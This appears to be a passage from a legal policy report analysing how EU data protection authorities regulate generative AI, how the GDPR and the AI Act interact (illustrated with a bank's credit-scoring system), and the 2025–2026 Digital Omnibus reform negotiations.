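During Meta's pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for a common position on AI models. The EDPB adopted the resulting *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December 2024. It sets out how national authorities should assess whether a model is anonymous, whether a developer can rely on legitimate interests, and what consequences unlawful training has.

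The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if the model contains no readable records. Some models can't be anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

For other models, two risks must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training: that someone could extract personal data from the model itself, and that someone could obtain it by asking the model questions, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that only employees can access may therefore meet this standard more easily than one released to the public.

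The developer has to support its claim with evidence, such as how it selected and filtered the data and how the model withstood known attacks. Resisting one kind of attack does not prove that the model can resist others. This standard will be difficult for a large public chatbot to meet, and it is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's general view that language models store no personal data.

**Whether legitimate interests can justify training.** Suppose a company wants to collect public web pages to train a chatbot. The EDPB applies the usual three-part test:

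1. **The interest.** It must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** The company must show that it could not reasonably achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way. If a model trained without personal data would do, the training fails the test. The amount of data must also be proportionate.
3. **Balancing.** Authorities look at how private the data are, how much the company collects, what harm could follow and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation.

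A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards. It might skip websites that object to scraping, replace names with false ones, or let people opt out without giving a reason. It might also wait after collecting the data before using it, to give people time to object. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards.

**What happens after unlawful training.** An authority can fine the developer, order it to erase some or all of the training data, or, if proportionate, order it to erase the model. The effect on later use depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data:

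| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that still contains personal data | Authorities decide case by case, and the unlawful training counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interests again |
| Another company uses such a model | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
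| The developer has made the model truly anonymous | The earlier breach does not make later use unlawful, though the GDPR covers any new personal data that users enter |

Even in the last situation, the authority can still punish the original training.

The opinion leaves a large gap because it doesn't analyse the ban on processing sensitive data. The CJEU has held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Text scraped from the web almost certainly includes information about someone's health, religion or politics, so a developer could pass the legitimate interests test and still break the law.

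Lawyers at Bird & Bird welcomed the EDPB's confirmation that legitimate interests can support AI development. But Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, thought the opinion went only part of the way towards practical answers. The Digital Omnibus proposals would add rules on AI training to the GDPR.

### Are data protection authorities really regulating generative AI?

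The Cross-Border Data Forum article is sceptical because, by March 2026, no European authority other than the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and the Garante had just lost. The author recalls another authority's representative promising shortly after the Italian fine that its own OpenAI decision would appear "imminently", but it never did. In July 2026 the Garante fined another generative AI company, the operator of Character.AI, only €158,000 for failings that included poor information for users and weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

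Yet the same article contains the best evidence for Zanfir-Fortuna's thesis. Within weeks of the Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. Meta delayed its training in Europe by nearly a year, and X gave up a source of training data. None of these changes required a fine. The author's further claim, that OpenAI would not have opened a European establishment voluntarily, is less convincing because the move also benefited the company by giving it a single lead regulator.

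The Data Protection Commission (DPC) makes a similar case for its own methods in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The DPC also said it had secured significant improvements in compliance, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. This is the regulator's judgment of its own work, and outsiders can't easily check what a company would have done without private discussions.

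Some critics think data protection authorities (DPAs) do too much. *AI at risk in the EU*, a 2025 academic article, argues that AI development is difficult in Europe because of how DPAs apply the GDPR and the complicated system for coordinating them. If this is right, it supports the claim that DPAs regulate generative AI, but it doesn't show that they regulate it well.

Zanfir-Fortuna's description is accurate if regulating means deciding whether and on what conditions a product can operate, as Italy did with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and Ireland did with Meta AI. It is much weaker if regulating means establishing rules that other companies can rely on, because negotiated changes bind only the company that agrees to them and leave undecided whether the original practice was lawful. More than three years after Italy's emergency order, no court has answered the order's central question of whether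 OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT on people's data.

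## How does FPF think the GDPR and the AI Act fit together?

FPF thinks the GDPR and the AI Act complement each other but need better coordination. It set out this view in its November 2022 article on the proposed AI Act and in its 2026 series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final Act includes provisions similar to several of the changes FPF suggested in 2022, including a right to an explanation, but it still gives people no general right to have a human reconsider a decision made with AI.

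### Which company is responsible for what

Fazlioglu (2026) explains in *EU AI Act* that the AI Act is a product safety law that also takes account of individual rights, while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. The AI Act therefore divides its duties between providers and deployers, whereas most GDPR duties fall on controllers.

In 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum matched the AI Act's roles to the GDPR's. The deployer is usually the controller once a system is in use, because it decides to run people's data through the system. The provider is usually the controller when it trains or tests the system on personal data. It may also be a processor, for example if it maintains the software for a customer and handles the customer's data under instructions.

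Most duties under the AI Act fall on providers, but once a system is in use, the GDPR applies mainly to deployers. A bank that buys scoring software is therefore responsible under the GDPR for how the software handles applicants' data, even though the seller knows far more about how it works.

FPF also asked whether a provider could be a joint controller with its customers. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the CJEU held that a religious community could share responsibility for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if the community never saw the notes. A provider that decides a system's purpose and what data it needs might similarly share responsibility with its customers. The final AI Act doesn't settle this, so FPF's mapping is a good starting point, but the answer still depends on the facts of each arrangement.

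### Legal bases, bias and scraped data

To check whether a credit score disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity, but Article 9 GDPR normally forbids processing such data. Article 10(5) AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. FPF suggested that this provision could work with the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, which requires a law with suitable safeguards.

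FPF wanted those safeguards to be clearer than they were in the proposal. The final version is more specific and requires the provider to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias.

Article 10(5) doesn't specify where a provider can get the data. FPF used the cases against Clearview AI to show why scraping it from the web is risky. Clearview collected billions of photographs of faces from websites and sold a face-search service to police forces. Several European DPAs found that it had no valid legal basis, and the Italian authority fined it €20 million in 2022.

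The fact that the photographs were public did not help Clearview. The GDPR lifts its ban on processing sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the EDPB reads this exception narrowly. The CJEU did the same in a 2023 case about Meta, requiring that the person deliberately chose to make the information available to everyone. This supports FPF's warning that providers will struggle to justify scraping sensitive data, since getting consent is often not feasible and legitimate interests alone can't lift the Article 9 ban. The AI Act now also bans the kind of face scraping that Clearview did.

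FPF also asked legislators for clear rules on collecting personal data to train AI, at least for high-risk systems. The final Act requires providers to document where their data came from but does not specify when they may scrape it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for consultation in July 2026, fill part of this gap. In them, the EDPB advises private companies to define precisely what they collect, filter out certain categories of data, and skip websites whose operators clearly oppose scraping. The guidelines offer only indirect help to a company building a credit score.

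### Impact assessments

A deployer often has to carry out a DPIA on software that another company built. Article 26(9) AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's instructions in the DPIA. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, input data and human oversight measures. FPF noted that deployers could also use them to write privacy notices and keep the records that the GDPR requires.

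FPF also expected deployers to benefit from the provider's technical documentation, which describes the system's logic, main design choices, training data and possible discriminatory effects. This is less certain, because the provider prepares that documentation for the authorities and the Act gives customers no general right to see it. A bank that needs it would be wise to ask for it in the contract.

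The provider's duties also apply only to high-risk systems, whereas the GDPR can require a DPIA for other systems too. FPF gives social media recommender systems and AI used for behavioural advertising as examples.

The FRIA did not exist in the 2021 proposal. Article 27 of the final Act requires it from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

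- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which people and groups the system could affect, and what harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

A DPIA covers the risks of processing personal data, while a FRIA covers harm from using the system, whatever its source. The deployer must report the results of a FRIA to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act. The deployer has to consult the DPA about a DPIA only if high risks remain despite its precautions.

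Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already covers something the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) requires, the FRIA should complement it. A bank can therefore reuse much of its DPIA, but it still has to satisfy both the GDPR and the AI Act, and possibly two regulators.

### What people can demand

Article 86 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that can apply even when a human made the final decision. Its overlap with the GDPR is only partial:

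| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions covered** | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | At least those covered by Article 22 | Based on the output of most high-risk systems, with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| **What the person gets** | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, if the controller relies on contract or consent | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
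| **Who must provide it** | Controller | Controller | Deployer |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If software alone refuses a loan, the applicant would normally rely on Article 15(1)(h), which the CJEU interpreted generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If a loan officer refuses it after considering an AI score, Article 86 becomes more important. But it does not let the applicant demand a new decision, so it closes only part of the gap that FPF identified in 2022.

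According to the Future of Privacy Forum, following the AI Act's rules on human oversight does "not necessarily" take a system outside Article 22 GDPR. Article 14 AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, for example by letting them override its output, but this doesn't guarantee that staff at a bank using the system will oversee it. FPF drew on the Portuguese exam-monitoring decision and on court cases about Dutch gun licence applicants and Austrian jobseekers, and concluded that reviewers also need instructions or training on when to depart from a recommendation.

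The final Act partly achieves this. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an employee can monitor a system's overall performance without looking at individual applications, which would leave the decisions solely automated.

### A bank's credit score under both laws

Suppose a bank buys AI software that scores loan applicants on their income, debts and payment history. The bank first has to check that the AI Act's ban on social scoring doesn't apply. The Future of Privacy Forum explains the ban using the Commission's February 2025 guidelines. The ban covers AI that evaluates people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate.

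A credit score evaluates people, and paying debts counts as social behaviour, so credit scoring could fall under the AI Act's ban on social scoring. It normally doesn't, because the bank uses relevant financial data to make a financial decision, and refusing a loan to someone unlikely to repay it is proportionate. The answer could change if the software also scored applicants on unrelated personal characteristics. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of a credit agency assessing people for housing loans. The ban can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision, if the score plays a sufficiently significant role.

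The scoring system is still high-risk, because Annex III of the AI Act lists creditworthiness assessment. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people. The software company must therefore manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data and write instructions for the bank. The company is also normally the controller for any personal data it used to train the system.

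The bank is the controller for its applicants' data. It needs a legal basis, a DPIA and a FRIA, and Article 26(11) AI Act requires it to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. Article 22 GDPR also applies if the software refuses applications by itself. The SCHUFA judgment suggests that it may also apply if a loan officer nearly always follows the score.

Consumer credit law adds protection that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act provides. The Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to use sensitive data or data from social networks when they assess creditworthiness. The 2023 version, which applies from November 2026, also lets consumers request human intervention and a review when an assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. This gives many borrowers a right that FPF found missing from the GDPR, though only for loans the Directive covers.

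The Future of Privacy Forum found the rules less clear for a bank that builds the software itself. The Commission's guidelines treat in-house development as a way of putting a system into service, which the AI Act covers. But Article 2(8) of the Act excludes development work done before a system is put into service.

### How FPF's 2022 suggestions compare with the final Act

| FPF's suggestion | Counterpart in the final AI Act |
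|---|---|
| Make providers help deployers comply with the GDPR, even for systems that are not high-risk | Partial: providers must supply instructions, but only for high-risk systems |
| Give deployers duties on data quality and accuracy | Partial: the input data they control must be relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26(4)) |
| Tell people about high-risk systems that affect them, even when a human decides | Yes: a duty to inform them (Article 26(11)) and a right to an explanation (Article 86) |
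| Prepare human reviewers to judge a system's output | Yes: competence, training and authority (Article 26(2)) |
| Set clearer safeguards for sensitive data used against bias | Yes: detailed conditions (Article 10(5)) |
| Set rules on collecting personal data for training | No clear rules on when scraping is lawful |
| Add the Amsterdam court's factors on significant effects to risk management | No |
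| Extend redress for people harmed by AI | Partial: complaints to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) and explanations, but no general right to contest a decision |

FPF also expected GDPR cases to indicate which uses legislators might add to the high-risk list. Emotion recognition fits this prediction. FPF had pointed to the Hungarian bank that analysed customers' voices, and the final Act makes emotion recognition generally high-risk and bans most uses in workplaces and schools. Legislators also dropped an exemption for small providers that build credit-scoring systems for their own use. They did not add two other uses FPF had mentioned, behavioural advertising and tax fraud detection.

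None of these matches shows that FPF influenced the Act. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had already asked for closer alignment with the GDPR in 2021, and many other organisations lobbied on the text.

### What if a banned practice meets an Article 22 exception?

Suppose an insurer asks customers for explicit consent to a score based on their social lives, then automatically refuses cover to anyone with a low score. The AI Act probably bans this as social scoring, but Article 22 GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, makes an exception for explicit consent. The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law prevails here, given that the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR.

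The AI Act's ban most likely still applies. An Article 22 exception removes one GDPR restriction but doesn't entitle the insurer to make the decision, and the insurer can obey both laws by not using the score. The case would be harder if another EU law specifically authorised the decision. National law could not override the ban.

FPF supports its concern by noting that DPAs have allowed some facial recognition and found fixable faults in emotion recognition. Two cases from FPF's 2022 report fit that description, but neither clearly conflicts with the AI Act's bans. In one, the football club Brøndby used facial recognition to check spectators, which falls outside the ban on real-time facial recognition because that ban covers law enforcement. The other case involved a bank analysing its customers' emotions, and the Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools.

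FPF's request for EDPB guidance is still reasonable, because different authorities will interpret the bans. In France, the CNIL enforces five of them, while the audiovisual and consumer protection authorities enforce those on manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people. Ireland's draft law would have the central bank enforce the bans in the financial services it regulates. When FPF published the first *Red Lines* article in early 2026, no authority had announced any action under the bans.

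### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed one Digital Omnibus law to amend the GDPR and other digital rules, and another to amend the AI Act. Parliament approved the AI Act changes in June 2026, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

The Commission wants to replace the right in Article 22 GDPR not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. The proposal would also let a company argue that automation is necessary for a contract even if a human could make the decision. That would help the bank in the credit-score example, since its employees could assess applications themselves. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban. The contract change probably matters more than the switch from a right to a list, because fully automated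 decisions outside the list would still be unlawful.

The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, removed the change from their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists the main GDPR amendments in the Council's October position, and none of those listed is to Article 22.

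The Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor considered this unnecessary, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council rejected the article in its draft of 15 April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports.

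*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that on 21 October the Council agreed that companies could train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, with Article 6 GDPR as the legal basis and a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. The Council's text on legitimate interests may change less than the dispute suggests, because the EDPB had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that this basis can support AI training. The Council's proposal to allow some use of sensitive data in training could matter more, since the opinion did not resolve that problem.

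The institutions can negotiate a final text once Parliament agrees its own position, which it had planned to do in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful because, in December 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament had paused its talks over divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that they agreed on these delays even when talks on other points broke down in April. The Commission also proposed moving the Article 10(5) rule on bias into a new Article 4a and extending it beyond high-risk systems. According to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital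 Omnibus skepticism*, Marina Kaljurand, one of the MEPs leading Parliament's work on the omnibus, objected that this implied AI needs fewer safeguards than other data processing.

The Commission presents the reforms partly as a way to reconcile overlapping laws. Business groups have generally welcomed that aim but have been less happy with the results. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* criticized the Council for moving much of the remaining GDPR reform into explanatory passages and EDPB guidance, which do not bind companies or courts in the same way. Other critics think the reforms sacrifice people's rights. In *KI*, the privacy group noyb accused the Irish Council presidency of putting AI companies' profits ahead of fundamental rights.

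The complaint about duplication is stronger for paperwork, such as a bank's DPIA and FRIA, than for substantive rights, because Article 86 AI Act only fills gaps in existing rights. Merging the two assessments would not require weakening Article 22 GDPR. FPF's *Red Lines* articles mention the omnibus but don't argue for or against its changes to the GDPR.

### The joint guidelines

The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. In March 2026 an EU official said they would not wait for the omnibus negotiations to finish (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). By June they hoped to adopt a final version before the end of the year (IAPP, *A view from Brussels*). They do not appear to have published a draft by early December, so that date is unrealistic.

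An EDPB legal officer said in June that the guidelines would cover areas such as transparency and risk assessment. The guidelines could therefore help the bank combine its DPIA and FRIA, and decide whether Article 15(1)(h) or Article 86 governs an applicant's request. The authorities have not said whether the guidelines will also answer FPF's question about banned practices.
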